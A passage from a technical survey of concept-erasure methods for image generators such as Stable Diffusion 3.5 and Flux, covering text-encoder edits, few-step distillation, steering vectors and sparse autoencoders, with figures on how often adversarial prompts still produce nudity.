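TEA aligns every token because the concept leaks into neighbouring tokens. Farashah and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by aligning only the words that name or describe nudity. MMA's adversarial prompts then succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% when they aligned all tokens. Aligning only those words degraded ordinary images slightly less, with a CLIP score of 30.88 instead of 30.65. So the leakage that critics associate with T5 matters even in a model that has only CLIP.

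For Stable Diffusion 3.5, all three encoders were trained, each with its own discriminator. The edited T5 and the matching CLIP encoder were then moved into Flux without retraining. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that produced images in which NudeNet detected nudity. P4D is another set of such prompts.

| Model | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, unedited | 43.30 | 37.97 | 47.11 |
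| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with TEA | 5.40 | 6.33 | 10.74 |
| Flux, unedited | 67.90 | 72.15 | 58.68 |
| Flux with TEA | 12.20 | 48.10 | 13.22 |

These results show that T5 doesn't prevent erasure when the edit includes T5. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the edit lowered the CLIP score from 32.25 to 31.13. Artistic styles were harder to separate. After TEA erased Van Gogh, a measure of visual change was 0.46 for prompts that named him and 0.26 for prompts that named other artists, so the other artists' images changed more than half as much as his.

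False positives from NudeNet partly explain the high Ring-A-Bell figure for Flux. Farashah and colleagues found that it had flagged clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. When LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety, assessed the same pictures, the Ring-A-Bell rate fell from 46.84% before TEA to 16.46% after it. For MMA, the rate fell from 11.5% to 0.3%. The Flux figures measure only removal, not how well the transferred encoders preserve ordinary images.

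Comparing TEA with HiRM on Flux doesn't reliably show how much the T5 edit adds, because the test conditions must have differed considerably. Unedited Flux produced nudity for 67.9% of MMA prompts in the TEA experiments but 25.4% in the HiRM experiments. Neither group tested a generator that encodes prompts with a vision-language model such as Qwen2.5-VL.

### Swapping the encoder back

Moving TEA into Flux only required replacing the original encoders with two edited ones. Loading clean encoders should undo the erasure just as easily. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from the design, because the generator is unchanged and clean encoders would restore the original model. The same applies to HiRM when it is the only edit. Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who modify the weights, and they leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

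Keeping the original model private does little to prevent someone from replacing an edited encoder, because CLIP and T5 are available separately from the generators that use them. An edited encoder would be harder to replace if the developer had trained it together with the generator and released only the edited version. Qwen-Image-2.0 doesn't meet this condition, since its encoder is a frozen copy of Qwen3-VL.

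If the developer has also edited the generator, that edit still gives some protection after someone swaps in a clean text encoder. In the HiRM experiments on Flux, restoring the clean CLIP encoder to the model edited with Concept Ablation would raise Ring-A-Bell's success rate from about 3% to 12%, far below the unedited model's 88%.

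## Does erasure work on few-step generators?

Erasure methods designed for many-step models remove less nudity from few-step models. Newer methods that account for few-step generation remove most of the nudity, some after only minutes of training.

### Two kinds of distillation

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). Developers of image generators use distillation for two purposes.

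Guidance distillation reduces the compute needed for each step. A guidance-distilled model takes the guidance scale as an extra input and produces the guided prediction in one pass of the network instead of two. Flux Dev is a guidance-distilled version of Flux Pro, whose weights have not been released, and it still takes about 50 steps per image.

Few-step distillation reduces the number of steps, usually to between one and four. The student starts as a copy of the teacher and learns to cover in one large step what the teacher covers in many. There are several ways to train it:

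- In adversarial distillation, the student imitates the teacher and also tries to fool a discriminator that judges whether an image looks real. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in this way. Flux Schnell comes from a variant that works on latents, but its developers haven't said which model was the teacher.
- In consistency distillation, the student predicts the clean image directly from a noisy latent. The teacher then takes one small step towards the image, and a slowly updated copy of the student predicts the clean image again from there. Training makes the two predictions agree, so that every point on the path leads to the same image.
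- Shortcut consistency flow matching (SCFM) applies a similar idea to velocities. If two successive small steps have velocities of 2.0 and 3.0, the student learns to take one step of double length at 2.5.

Adversarial students usually imitate a guided teacher. Guidance at a fixed strength therefore becomes part of their weights, and users can't turn it down.

### Faster models before and after editing

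*Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) is the most detailed study of the problem. Ziv and Sharif distilled Flux Dev themselves with SCFM to get a Flux student with a known teacher. They generated five images for each of 1,000 explicit prompts, because the I2P prompts produced too little nudity. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. SD3.5 is Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the Turbo, SCFM and Schnell models each took four steps.

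| Method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | Flux Dev | Flux SCFM | Flux Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 17.9 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 | 18.2 |

Both students whose teachers are known produce more nudity than their teachers, even without any editing. The Flux student did so even though Ziv and Sharif had filtered explicit images out of its training data. However, they ran the student at a guidance scale of 5 and its teacher, Flux Dev, at 3.5, and the stronger guidance may account for part of the increase.

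Taking fewer steps without retraining the model has a smaller effect. Going from 50 steps to 16 raised Flux Dev's rate from 25.6% to 28.1%, and from 8.2% to 10.0% when the model had been edited with EraseAnything. Going from 28 steps to 16 raised SD3.5 Large's rate from 24.3% to 24.9%.

All three erasure methods leave more nudity in the students than in their teachers, but part of this gap existed before the edit. As a share of the original rate, ESD removes 66% of nudity from SD3.5 Large and 53% from Turbo. EraseAnything removes 39% from the teacher but only 7% from the student. UCE removes more from Turbo (30%) than from Large (24%), and on Flux it removes 18% from the teacher and 15% from the student. UCE solves for its edit without running the denoising process, so few-step distillation seems to interfere mainly with methods that train on the model's predictions.

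Developers can also erase a concept earlier. Ziv and Sharif compared three approaches using EraseAnything:

- erase the concept from the teacher, then distil the edited teacher;
- distil first, then erase the concept from the student;
- train the erasure LoRA on the teacher and load it into an existing student.

All three left more nudity than EraseAnything left in the teacher. The transferred LoRA came closest, which suggests that a student can respond to a good edit and that the hard part is learning the edit from the student. But transferring a LoRA requires the teacher's weights and a student with the same architecture. Erasing before distillation requires a new distillation run for every concept, and Ziv and Sharif didn't try it on SD3.5 because adversarial distillation takes too many resources.

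### Why training on the student works less well

Ziv and Sharif tested one possible explanation, that speed and erasure require opposite changes to the weights, and found no such conflict at the start of SCFM distillation. They began distilling Flux Dev and SD3.5 Large and computed the ESD gradient at regular intervals without applying it. The average cosine between the SCFM and ESD gradients stayed between −0.016 and 0.016, where −1 would mean direct opposition. The test doesn't cover adversarial distillation, which changes a model much more.

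Another possible explanation is that students are fragile. Ziv and Sharif made small random changes to the latent or the weights and measured how much the predicted velocity shifted. Flux Schnell was more than four times as sensitive as Flux Dev to both kinds of change, and SD3.5 Turbo was about twice as sensitive as its teacher. Sensitivity was greatest close to pure noise, where few-step models determine the most about the image. However, Flux SCFM was no more sensitive than Flux Dev, so fragility can't explain why EraseAnything removed only 50% of nudity from it, compared with 68% from Flux Dev.

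Ziv and Sharif's third explanation concerns the direction that ESD reverses, which is the difference between the prediction for the concept and the prediction without text:

$$\delta = v_{\text{concept}} - v_{\text{none}}.$$

Baked-in guidance makes this difference larger. In the earlier example, the model predicts 0.2 without text and 1.0 with the concept as prompt, so ESD's target at a strength of 1 is −0.6. A student that perfectly imitates a teacher with a guidance scale of 3.5 would predict 0.2 + 3.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 3.0 for the concept. If its prediction without text is still 0.2, the ESD target becomes 0.2 − (3.0 − 0.2) = −2.6. Training then has to move the prediction by 5.6 instead of 1.6.

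The longer difference isn't a mistake in itself, because in the ideal case the student's target is exactly what an erased teacher would produce with guidance. If ESD brought the teacher's prediction to −0.6, guidance at 3.5 would turn that into 0.2 + 3.5 × (−0.6 − 0.2), which is also −2.6.

A change in the direction of $\delta$ does more harm. Adversarial distillation on latents and SCFM never train the prediction without text directly, but it drifts during training because it shares weights with the prediction for prompts. Suppose a second number describes the background, and the teacher predicts 0.5 for it with or without the concept, so the two predictions cancel out. If the student still predicts 0.5 with the concept but its prediction without text has drifted to 1.5, ESD's target for the background becomes 1.5 − (0.5 − 1.5) = 2.5. Erasing the concept would then also distort the background.

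Measurements on 1,000 noisy images show that such a change occurs. The cosine between the student's $\delta$ for "nudity" and the teacher's was 0.30 for SD3.5 Turbo and 0.64 for Flux SCFM, where 1 would mean the same direction. For Flux Schnell it was 0.07, but the comparison was with Flux Dev, which may not be its teacher. The students' differences were also longer than those of the models they were compared with, up to four times as long for Turbo and five times for Schnell.

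Ziv and Sharif name baked-in guidance as a main cause, but their evidence supports this only for the length of $\delta$, not its direction. Raising Flux Dev's guidance input from 1.0 to 3.5 made $\delta$ 3.6 times as long, but its cosine with Schnell's $\delta$ rose only from 0.055 to 0.068. Removing the extra guidance during erasure training didn't improve erasure. With the guidance input at 1, EraseAnything left nudity in 13.8% of Flux Dev's images instead of 8.2%, and in 26.3% of Flux SCFM's instead of 16.3%. Ziv and Sharif describe their experiments as a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

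### DICE: erasing a concept from the student itself

DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure), the method that Ziv and Sharif built on this diagnosis, needs only the finished student. It combines the ESD loss and EraseAnything's attention-map penalty with a preservation loss, and it changes which latents the model trains on:

1. A frozen copy of the student generates an image of the concept.
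2. DICE mixes this image's latent with fresh noise, at a noise level drawn evenly from the whole range.
3. The edited and frozen students both predict a velocity for the mixture, and the three losses update a LoRA.

ESD normally gets its training latents by running the sampler partway. A few-step model passes through only a few noise levels in that run, mostly high ones, where the model is most fragile and $\delta$ is most distorted. For a one-step model, every training latent would be pure noise.

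The preservation loss is the squared difference between the edited and frozen students' velocities. In the published formula, it applies to the same concept prompt as the ESD loss, so it also limits the erasure. With equal weights on these two losses and no attention penalty, the prediction in the example would settle at 0.2, which is halfway between −2.6 and 3.0 and equals the prediction without text.

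Training with DICE takes 100 updates and about five minutes on one GPU. DICE reduced the nudity rate from 32.3% to 3.2% on SD3.5 Turbo, from 23.5% to 4.6% on Flux Schnell and from 32.8% to 5.3% on Flux SCFM. Image quality fell slightly. On HPSv2, a score from a model trained on people's preferences between images, Flux Schnell dropped from 0.291 to 0.289 and SD3.5 Turbo from 0.287 to 0.283.

The remaining nudity matters more if a user can try repeatedly. With five attempts per prompt, between 12% and 19% of prompts still produced at least one image with nudity, and hostile prompts succeed more often. Results were also less favorable with a second detector, which uses CLIP and still flagged 43% of Turbo's images, down from 66%. On the milder I2P prompts, ESD did as well as DICE on Flux SCFM, with nudity in 1.75% of images compared with 1.84% for DICE.

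Ziv and Sharif tested their two changes by reversing one at a time. Each cell gives the percentage of images with nudity, followed by the HPSv2 score.

| Model | Full DICE | Latents from a sampling run | Standard flow-matching preservation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 3.2 (0.283) | 2.7 (0.265) | 12.5 (0.277) |
| Flux Schnell | 4.6 (0.289) | 8.0 (0.279) | 10.3 (0.288) |
| Flux SCFM | 5.3 (0.277) | 1.3 (0.265) | 6.0 (0.275) |

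Taking latents from a sampling run removed more nudity from two of the three models but made the images visibly worse, so the new latents mainly protect image quality. The preservation loss matters most for the two adversarial students, which no longer predict the standard flow-matching velocity. The standard loss therefore pulls them away from their few-step behavior, starting with the first update. The table doesn't show how much is due to the attention penalty or to the large LoRA, which also changes the attention values.

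DICE reduced violence less than nudity. The share of images that a classifier flagged as violent fell from 56% to 22% on SD3.5 Turbo, from 60% to 32% on Flux Schnell and from 60% to 38% on Flux SCFM.

### Training on the finished image

A loss that looks only at the finished image avoids the distorted difference between two predictions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, use such a loss on Flux Schnell. Let $F_\theta(x_T, c)$ be the result of a complete sampling run from noise $x_T$ with prompt $c$, and let $\theta^*$ be the original model. For a target concept $c$ and neutral prompts $n$, training minimises the average of

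$$\|F_\theta(x_T, c) - F_{\theta^*}(x_T, \varnothing)\|^2 + \beta\,\|F_\theta(x_T, n) - F_{\theta^*}(x_T, n)\|^2.$$

The first term makes a prompt for the concept produce the same image as the empty prompt ($\varnothing$). The second term keeps neutral images unchanged.

When the training error is measured on the finished image, it has to be traced back through every sampling step. Storing all the intermediate calculations would take too much memory, so Zhang and colleagues store only the result of each step and recompute the rest. Memory use then doesn't depend on the number of steps, but computing time still increases with it, which favors few-step models.

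The method also learns a mask that switches off individual neurons in the feed-forward and normalisation layers, rather than adjusting the weights gradually. Masking these layers left nudity in 4% of images, compared with 34% when masking attention. Feed-forward weights were a poor target for Z-Erase, but unlike Z-Erase, the mask also affects image tokens.

On nudity prompts written by a language model, the rate fell from 64% to 4%, compared with 22% for ESD and 42% for Concept Ablation. On one set of Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, it fell from 82% to 19%, compared with 45% for ESD. FID rose only from 40.4 to 41.3. Small objects were much harder to erase. A vision-language model still found guns, knives and drugs in 43% of images. The rate for characters such as Batman and the Hulk was 10%.

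The result depends on the choice of training prompts. Zhang and colleagues use only 20, all with consistent backgrounds, so that the mask responds to the concept and not to changes in the background. Without this selection, 28% of images still showed nudity. The figures also can't be used to rank this method against DICE, because the two groups' tests differ too much. For example, ESD removed about two thirds of nudity from Flux Schnell in Zhang and colleagues' test but only a quarter in Ziv and Sharif's.

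### Learning from pairs of images

Preference-driven unlearning trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe images to favor the safe one. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to few-step models with a method called CePU. The model produces its own training pairs. It generates an unsafe image, adds moderate noise, and denoises the result with a safe prompt, so both images have the same layout.

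The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), depends on how likely the model is to produce each image. For an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the noise prediction is a good substitute for this likelihood because it is proportional to the error in the predicted clean image. Some consistency models calculate the clean image with a different formula that mixes in part of the noisy input, so the two errors are no longer proportional.

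CePU instead measures how consistent the model is. It adds the same noise to an image at two neighboring levels and compares the clean images that the model predicts from each. Let $\Delta$ be the squared difference between the two predictions, minus the same quantity for a frozen copy of the model. For a safe image (+) and an unsafe one (−), both with the unsafe prompt, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big),$$

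where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both $\Delta$ values are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training lowers $\Delta^+$ to −0.1 and raises $\Delta^-$ to 0.3. With $\beta$ at 10, the loss falls to 0.02. The model has become more consistent on the safe image and less consistent on the unsafe one. A second loss keeps its predictions for safe images and prompts close to those of the frozen copy.

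The derivation drops the terms that link different noise levels, so Patel and colleagues call their measure a heuristic. The measure also worked on SD-Turbo, a few-step model that isn't trained for consistency. On six sets of prompts, CePU cut NudeNet's detections from 876 to 6, compared with 60 for ordinary DPO and 16 for SafetyDPO, an earlier preference method. On DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a consistency model, it cut them from 3,120 to 130, compared with 260 for DPO. Ordinary DPO therefore removed more than 90% of detections on both models, although Patel and colleagues describe unlearning with the old measure as ineffective. CePU's advantage in preservation is clearer for celebrities. After it erased Angelina Jolie from the same consistency model, a classifier still recognised other celebrities in 55% of images, compared with 68% before the edit, 33% after SafetyDPO and 9% after DPO.

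CePU drops the safe half of the loss for objects, because they have no obvious safe counterpart. It removed each of ten objects completely, and recognition of the others fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%. Training takes about 15 minutes on one GPU. Patel and colleagues report that erasing the concept from the original model and then distilling it gives similar results but takes far more compute. All these models are U-Nets based on Stable Diffusion, and the method has not been tested on few-step transformers.

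### Forgetting during distillation

A developer who is going to distil a model anyway can erase a concept in the same training run. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Score Forgetting Distillation*, do this while training a one-step generator. Their method uses scores, which point from a noisy image towards more probable ones and which a diffusion model's noise prediction supplies. Training alternates between two networks while the teacher stays frozen:

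1. A helper network learns the scores of the images that the one-step generator currently produces.
2. For a prompt to preserve, the generator changes so that its images' scores match the teacher's scores for the same prompt. For "Brad Pitt", they have to match the teacher's scores for "a middle aged man".

The procedure needs no real images. In a two-stage version, the developer distils the model first and then trains it to forget, which makes responding to a new request to forget faster. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the second stage took about 1,500 updates.

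The two-stage version reduced the rate at which a detector recognised Brad Pitt from 60.6% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.5% in the one-step student. ESD-x reached a slightly lower 2.0% on the many-step model, but 35% of its images contained no face, compared with 2% for the student. For prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images, the two-stage version reduced the rate of such images from 28.5% to 11.0%, compared with 16.9% for ESD-u. Distillation alone gave 26.9%, slightly less than the original model, so faster generation doesn't always make a model less safe.

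In *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to cases where no prompt identifies the unwanted images. They mix examples of these images with the student's output and train the student until the mixture matches what the teacher learned. If a tenth of the original data were airplanes, the examples would supply that tenth and the student would only have to learn the rest. Leonov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but not on a text-to-image model.

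## Do steering vectors and sparse autoencoders work on every architecture?

Steering vectors remove concepts from several diffusion transformers as well as from U-Nets, but researchers must find where to apply them in each architecture and usually compute new vectors. The evidence for sparse autoencoders comes mostly from U-Nets, where they detect concepts well but often spoil the image when used to steer it.

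### How a steering vector works

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". They record the activations at one place in the network and subtract the average without the concept from the average with it:

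$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}.$$

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector is (2, 0). Subtracting it during generation turns an activation of (4, 2) into (2, 2), which weakens the concept and leaves the second number unchanged. The model's weights don't change. Every network has activations, so the method seems to work on any architecture.

The best place to steer does depend on the architecture. CASteer, a method developed mainly for U-Nets, steers the output of the cross-attention layers. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, write its rule as

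$$c' = c - \beta\,\max(f \cdot c,\, 0)\,f,$$

where $c$ is the activation at one image location, $f$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and $\beta$ is the strength. The rule changes only locations whose activations point towards the concept, but related concepts point partly the same way. When Wu and colleagues erased the cartoon character Sonic, Snoopy turned into an ordinary dog.

Their own method, RASteer, also computes vectors for the concepts to preserve and removes part of what the target's vector shares with them. Suppose the target's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and a preserved concept's is (1, 0). The overlap is 0.6² = 0.36, so RASteer removes 1 − 0.36 = 64% of the shared 0.6 and then rescales the result to length 1. After RASteer erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier recognised Mickey Mouse in 99.6% of images, compared with 94.6% after CASteer. RASteer's tests cover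 only U-Nets.

### SHIFT: steering Flux after each block

Flux has no cross-attention outputs to steer, so *SHIFT* changes the text tokens in Flux's 19 dual-stream blocks. Each block computes an update and adds it to its input. A method could therefore intervene on either the update or the block's final output.

Suppose a state of 5 enters the block when the prompt includes the concept, and the block adds an update of 2, giving 7. Without the concept, a state of 3 enters and the update is 1, giving 4. Steering only the update changes it from 2 to 1, so the block outputs 6, which is still 2 too high because the incoming states already differed by 2. Steering the final output subtracts 7 − 4 = 3 and gives exactly 4. The result is exact for a single pair of prompts, but subtracting an average difference over many pairs only approximates it.

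The method works as follows:

1. For each prompt pair, record the text tokens after every dual-stream block at the first denoising step. Nudity uses 135 pairs and a cartoon character uses 20.
2. Average the differences separately for each block and token position, and scale each resulting vector to length 1.
3. During generation, subtract a multiple $\alpha$ of the matching vector from each token, then restore the token's original length.

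SHIFT also steers the pooled CLIP vector. In the blocks, the strength is $\alpha = \gamma c\eta$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed base strength and $c$ is the similarity between the prompt's and the concept's CLIP vectors, capped at 0.15. A small classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present in the activations, and $\eta$ is $1/(1-p) - 1$, capped at 20. With $\gamma$ at 225 and $c$ at 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives a strength of 22.5, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.5.

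The table shows nudity detections on the full I2P set. The figures for the other methods on Flux Dev come from the EraseAnything experiments.

| Method | Flux Schnell | Flux Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 612 | 605 |
| ESD | 426 | 506 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 199 |
| UCE | 364 | 173 |
| Concept Ablation | 342 | 344 |
| SHIFT | 105 | 152 |

On Schnell, FID rose only from 31.63 to 31.91. Steering the joint-attention output instead of the block output left 122 detections and raised FID to 33.9. Another table in the paper lists an FID of 68.7 for what appears to be the same attention setting, so it is unclear how much steering there worsens FID.

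One vector per block and token position, taken from the first step, can be used at every step. For Snoopy on Schnell, steering only the first two of four steps lowered the CLIP score from 28.0 to 18.8, almost the same as steering all four (18.7). Steering only the last two, when the text tokens have little influence on the image, lowered it to 26.5.

SHIFT works even when the prompt doesn't name the concept. Only 72 of the 4,703 I2P prompts refer to nudity explicitly, and on the rest SHIFT reduced nudity detections in Flux Dev's images by an estimated 73%. It was less effective on small details. At the highest strength tested, glasses still appeared in 52% of Schnell's images, down from 93%. The paper doesn't test prompts optimised against the steering, and, as with other runtime corrections, anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

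### One vector for many blocks

SHIFT stores a separate vector for every block and token position. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single vector for the whole network. The vector comes from a middle block, halfway through denoising, and points from the unwanted concept to a chosen replacement, for example from Taylor Swift to "a Caucasian woman". During generation, the method adds this vector to all text tokens in several consecutive blocks.

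They chose the middle block after adding random noise to different blocks among the 24 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Noise in early blocks made the image unrecognisable, and noise in late blocks changed only fine details. Noise in middle blocks changed the subject, such as Taylor Swift's face.

The best blocks for applying the vector differ from the best block for computing it. Without steering, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.602 on a celebrity detector. Steering several middle blocks lowered this only to 0.547, and steering several early blocks lowered it to 0.322 but distorted the images. Steering blocks 3 to 10 together lowered it to 0.020. Computing a separate vector for each block gave 0.029, which suggests the concept's direction stays similar from block to block.

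On Flux Dev, the same method lowered the celebrity score from 0.613 to 0.014, compared with 0.059 for ESD. The NudeNet score fell from 0.359 to 0.023 on nudity prompts and from 0.435 to 0.057 on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts. The attack prompts came from existing datasets, so the results don't show how the method would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Li and colleagues also measured preservation only on everyday captions, which wouldn't reveal the kind of damage to other celebrities that Wu and colleagues found for cartoon characters.

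### Sparse autoencoders

A steering vector can mix several concepts because a network spreads each one over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of features and keeps only the $k$ largest, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

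Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few features are active at a time, many come to represent something recognisable, such as a butterfly or a brick pattern.

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trains sparse autoencoders on a U-Net, using the output of cross-attention blocks in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. To find a concept's features, it scores each feature by its share of total activation on images with the concept minus its share on other images. On average, about two features per object score high enough to be selected.

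During generation, SAeUron multiplies each of these features by its average activation on images of the concept and by a negative number $\gamma$. For example, if a feature's value is 2 and its average is 1.5, $\gamma = -1$ changes the value to −3. A negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction, whereas zero would only remove the feature's contribution.

This worked better for styles than for objects. The benchmark's classifier failed to recognise the erased style in 96.8% of images and still recognised other styles in 98.7%. For objects, the figures were 84.2% and 90.1%. Cywiński and Deja also reported that SAeUron remained "highly robust" to adversarial prompts.

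*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) places the autoencoder in the text encoder instead. The user describes a concept in words, and the autoencoder converts the description into features. The method decodes these features, multiplies them by a negative strength and adds the result to the prompt's embedding. One trained autoencoder can therefore steer many concepts.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method reduced the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%. Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts, so four sets of adversarial prompts are a better test. On those, the average fell from 87.1% to 4.3%. MACE averaged 1.7% on the same prompts but lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions to 28.7, compared with 30.8 for Concept Steerers. For Flux, Kim and Ghadiyaram show example images in which nudity disappears as the steering strength increases.

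### Detecting a concept is easier than steering it

The benchmark behind SAeUron's results counts an erasure as successful whenever the classifier fails to recognise the object, even if the image is ruined. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2026) examines how often this happens. It tests SAeUron and two similar methods, SAEmnesia and G-SAE, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a fourth autoencoder on SDXL Turbo, a few-step U-Net.

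They first compared activations with and without steering. At SAeUron's median strength, 27.6% of the steered values fell outside the range of normal activations, and 83.7% did on SDXL Turbo. This is unsurprising because the multipliers are large. SAeUron tries strengths down to −30, which would change the feature value of 2 in the earlier example to −90.

Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to detect the concept. Their alternative, patch embedding replacement, marks the image patches where the concept's features are active, along with their immediate neighbours. It then overwrites each marked patch with a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same image, so every value comes from the model's own computation.

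The table gives the percentage of images in which the erased object was gone and the percentage in which a vision-language model detected artifacts such as grey blobs. Unedited Stable Diffusion had artifacts in 2% of images.

| Autoencoder | Object gone, steering | Object gone, replacement | Artifacts, steering | Artifacts, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.4 | 57.0 | 16.3 |
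| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 | 94.0 | 43.1 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo | 13.9 | 14.4 | 61.0 | 8.0 |

The difference was even larger when people compared SAEmnesia's two versions. They preferred replacement in 95.5% of the judgements that weren't ties. But replacement isn't enough by itself, since on SDXL Turbo the object still appeared about as often with replacement as with steering.

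Replacement doesn't make erasure robust either. When Cassano and colleagues attacked SAeUron with optimised prompt prefixes, the share of images without the erased object fell from 83.7% to 34.2%, or from 84.6% to 28.3% with replacement. The claim that SAeUron is robust therefore doesn't hold for objects. They didn't test erasing styles, where SAeUron did best and used the mildest multiplier, −1.

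SAeUron's results for nudity are also in doubt. Cassano and colleagues report that SAeUron cut detections on I2P from 743 to 18, while Wu and colleagues found a drop from 612 to only 372. Both used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and differences in how they set up SAeUron may explain the gap.

It is unclear whether autoencoder steering would push a transformer's activations out of range in the same way. SHIFT avoids one part of the problem by restoring each token vector's original length after steering. Its tests suggest that concepts are easy to detect in Flux. At the first denoising step, linear classifiers distinguished activations with a concept from those without it, with an average score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

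### What transfers: the recipe or the vector?

SHIFT's steering method has worked on at least two transformers, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut nudity detections from 267 to 29 without worsening FID, although the cap on the similarity $c$ had to be raised from 0.15 to 0.3.

A vector computed for one network is much less portable, because another network may represent the same concept in a different direction or with a different number of values. It can still work on a closely related model. Nudity vectors computed on Flux Schnell left 156 detections on Flux Dev, close to the 152 left by Dev's own vectors. The two models have the same design, and their nudity vectors point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.71.

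Autoencoders have similar limits. SAeUron needs one autoencoder for objects and another for styles because each reads a different block of the same U-Net. Concept Steerers can reuse an autoencoder in any generator with the same text encoder, but Kim and Ghadiyaram had to train one on new activations for SDXL Turbo, which has two text encoders.

Researchers can transfer steering vectors between unrelated models by translating them. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a safety vector in the language model Llama 3.1 from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They then ran 27,000 harmless texts through both Llama and an image generator's text encoder, and fitted a simple map from Llama's activations to the encoder's. The map converts the safety vector into one they can add to the encoder's output, so they don't need to run unsafe prompts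 through the encoder to obtain it.

The table shows the percentage of I2P prompts that produced an unsafe image, using a linear map.

| Vector added to the text encoder | Flux Schnell | Flux Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Random | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| Translated from Llama | 11.0 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Computed in the encoder itself | 8.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 9.1 |

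The translated vector did nearly as well as one computed directly in the target encoder. On Flux, a random vector had almost no effect, so the direction matters there. But on Qwen-Image and Z-Image, a random vector removed more than 40% of unsafe images, so part of the improvement may come from disturbing the encoder. The random vector also made images match their captions less closely than the translated one did. A different map, which only rotates the vector, cut Z-Image's unsafe rate to 0.2% but raised FID from 31.7 to 73.5.

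Poppi and colleagues also steered the text encoder of a video generator, and other researchers have computed refusal vectors directly in video models. But translating a vector between text encoders doesn't show that the image networks that use them also share directions.

It is therefore plausible that the method for building steering vectors and autoencoders works on every architecture, but not that a finished vector or autoencoder does. The evidence for the method from inside transformers also comes mainly from blocks that keep text and image tokens separate. SHIFT does not steer Flux's 38 single-stream blocks, and Poppi and colleagues steer Z-Image, which has only single-stream blocks, before the text reaches them.

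## How is a concept erased from a model that generates images token by token?

Autoregressive generators build an image from a sequence of discrete tokens instead of removing noise, but developers can still erase concepts from them by fine-tuning. Even ESD's negative guidance works if the predictions with and without the concept continue the same partial image. The strongest method for next-token models removes most nudity and nearly every Coca-Cola logo but leaves much of the gore.

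### Images as sequences of tokens

An autoregressive generator relies on an image tokenizer, which divides a picture into small patches and replaces each one with the closest entry in a learned visual vocabulary. A transformer then produces these entries much as a language model writes text:

1. It processes the prompt and all the image tokens so far.
2. It gives every entry in the visual vocabulary a score, called a logit.
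3. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampler draws one token.
4. The new token joins the sequence, and the cycle repeats, usually row by row from the top left.

When the sequence is complete, a decoder turns it into pixels.

*OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) edits three models that generate images token by token. Liquid adds 8,192 image entries to the vocabulary of the language model Gemma and uses 1,024 tokens for a 512 by 512 pixel image. Emu3-Gen has 32,768 image entries and uses 4,096 tokens for a 720 by 720 pixel image. Janus-Pro is lighter and produces 384 by 384 pixel images. All three apply classifier-free guidance to logits instead of noise predictions, so they supply the conditional and unconditional predictions that ESD needs.

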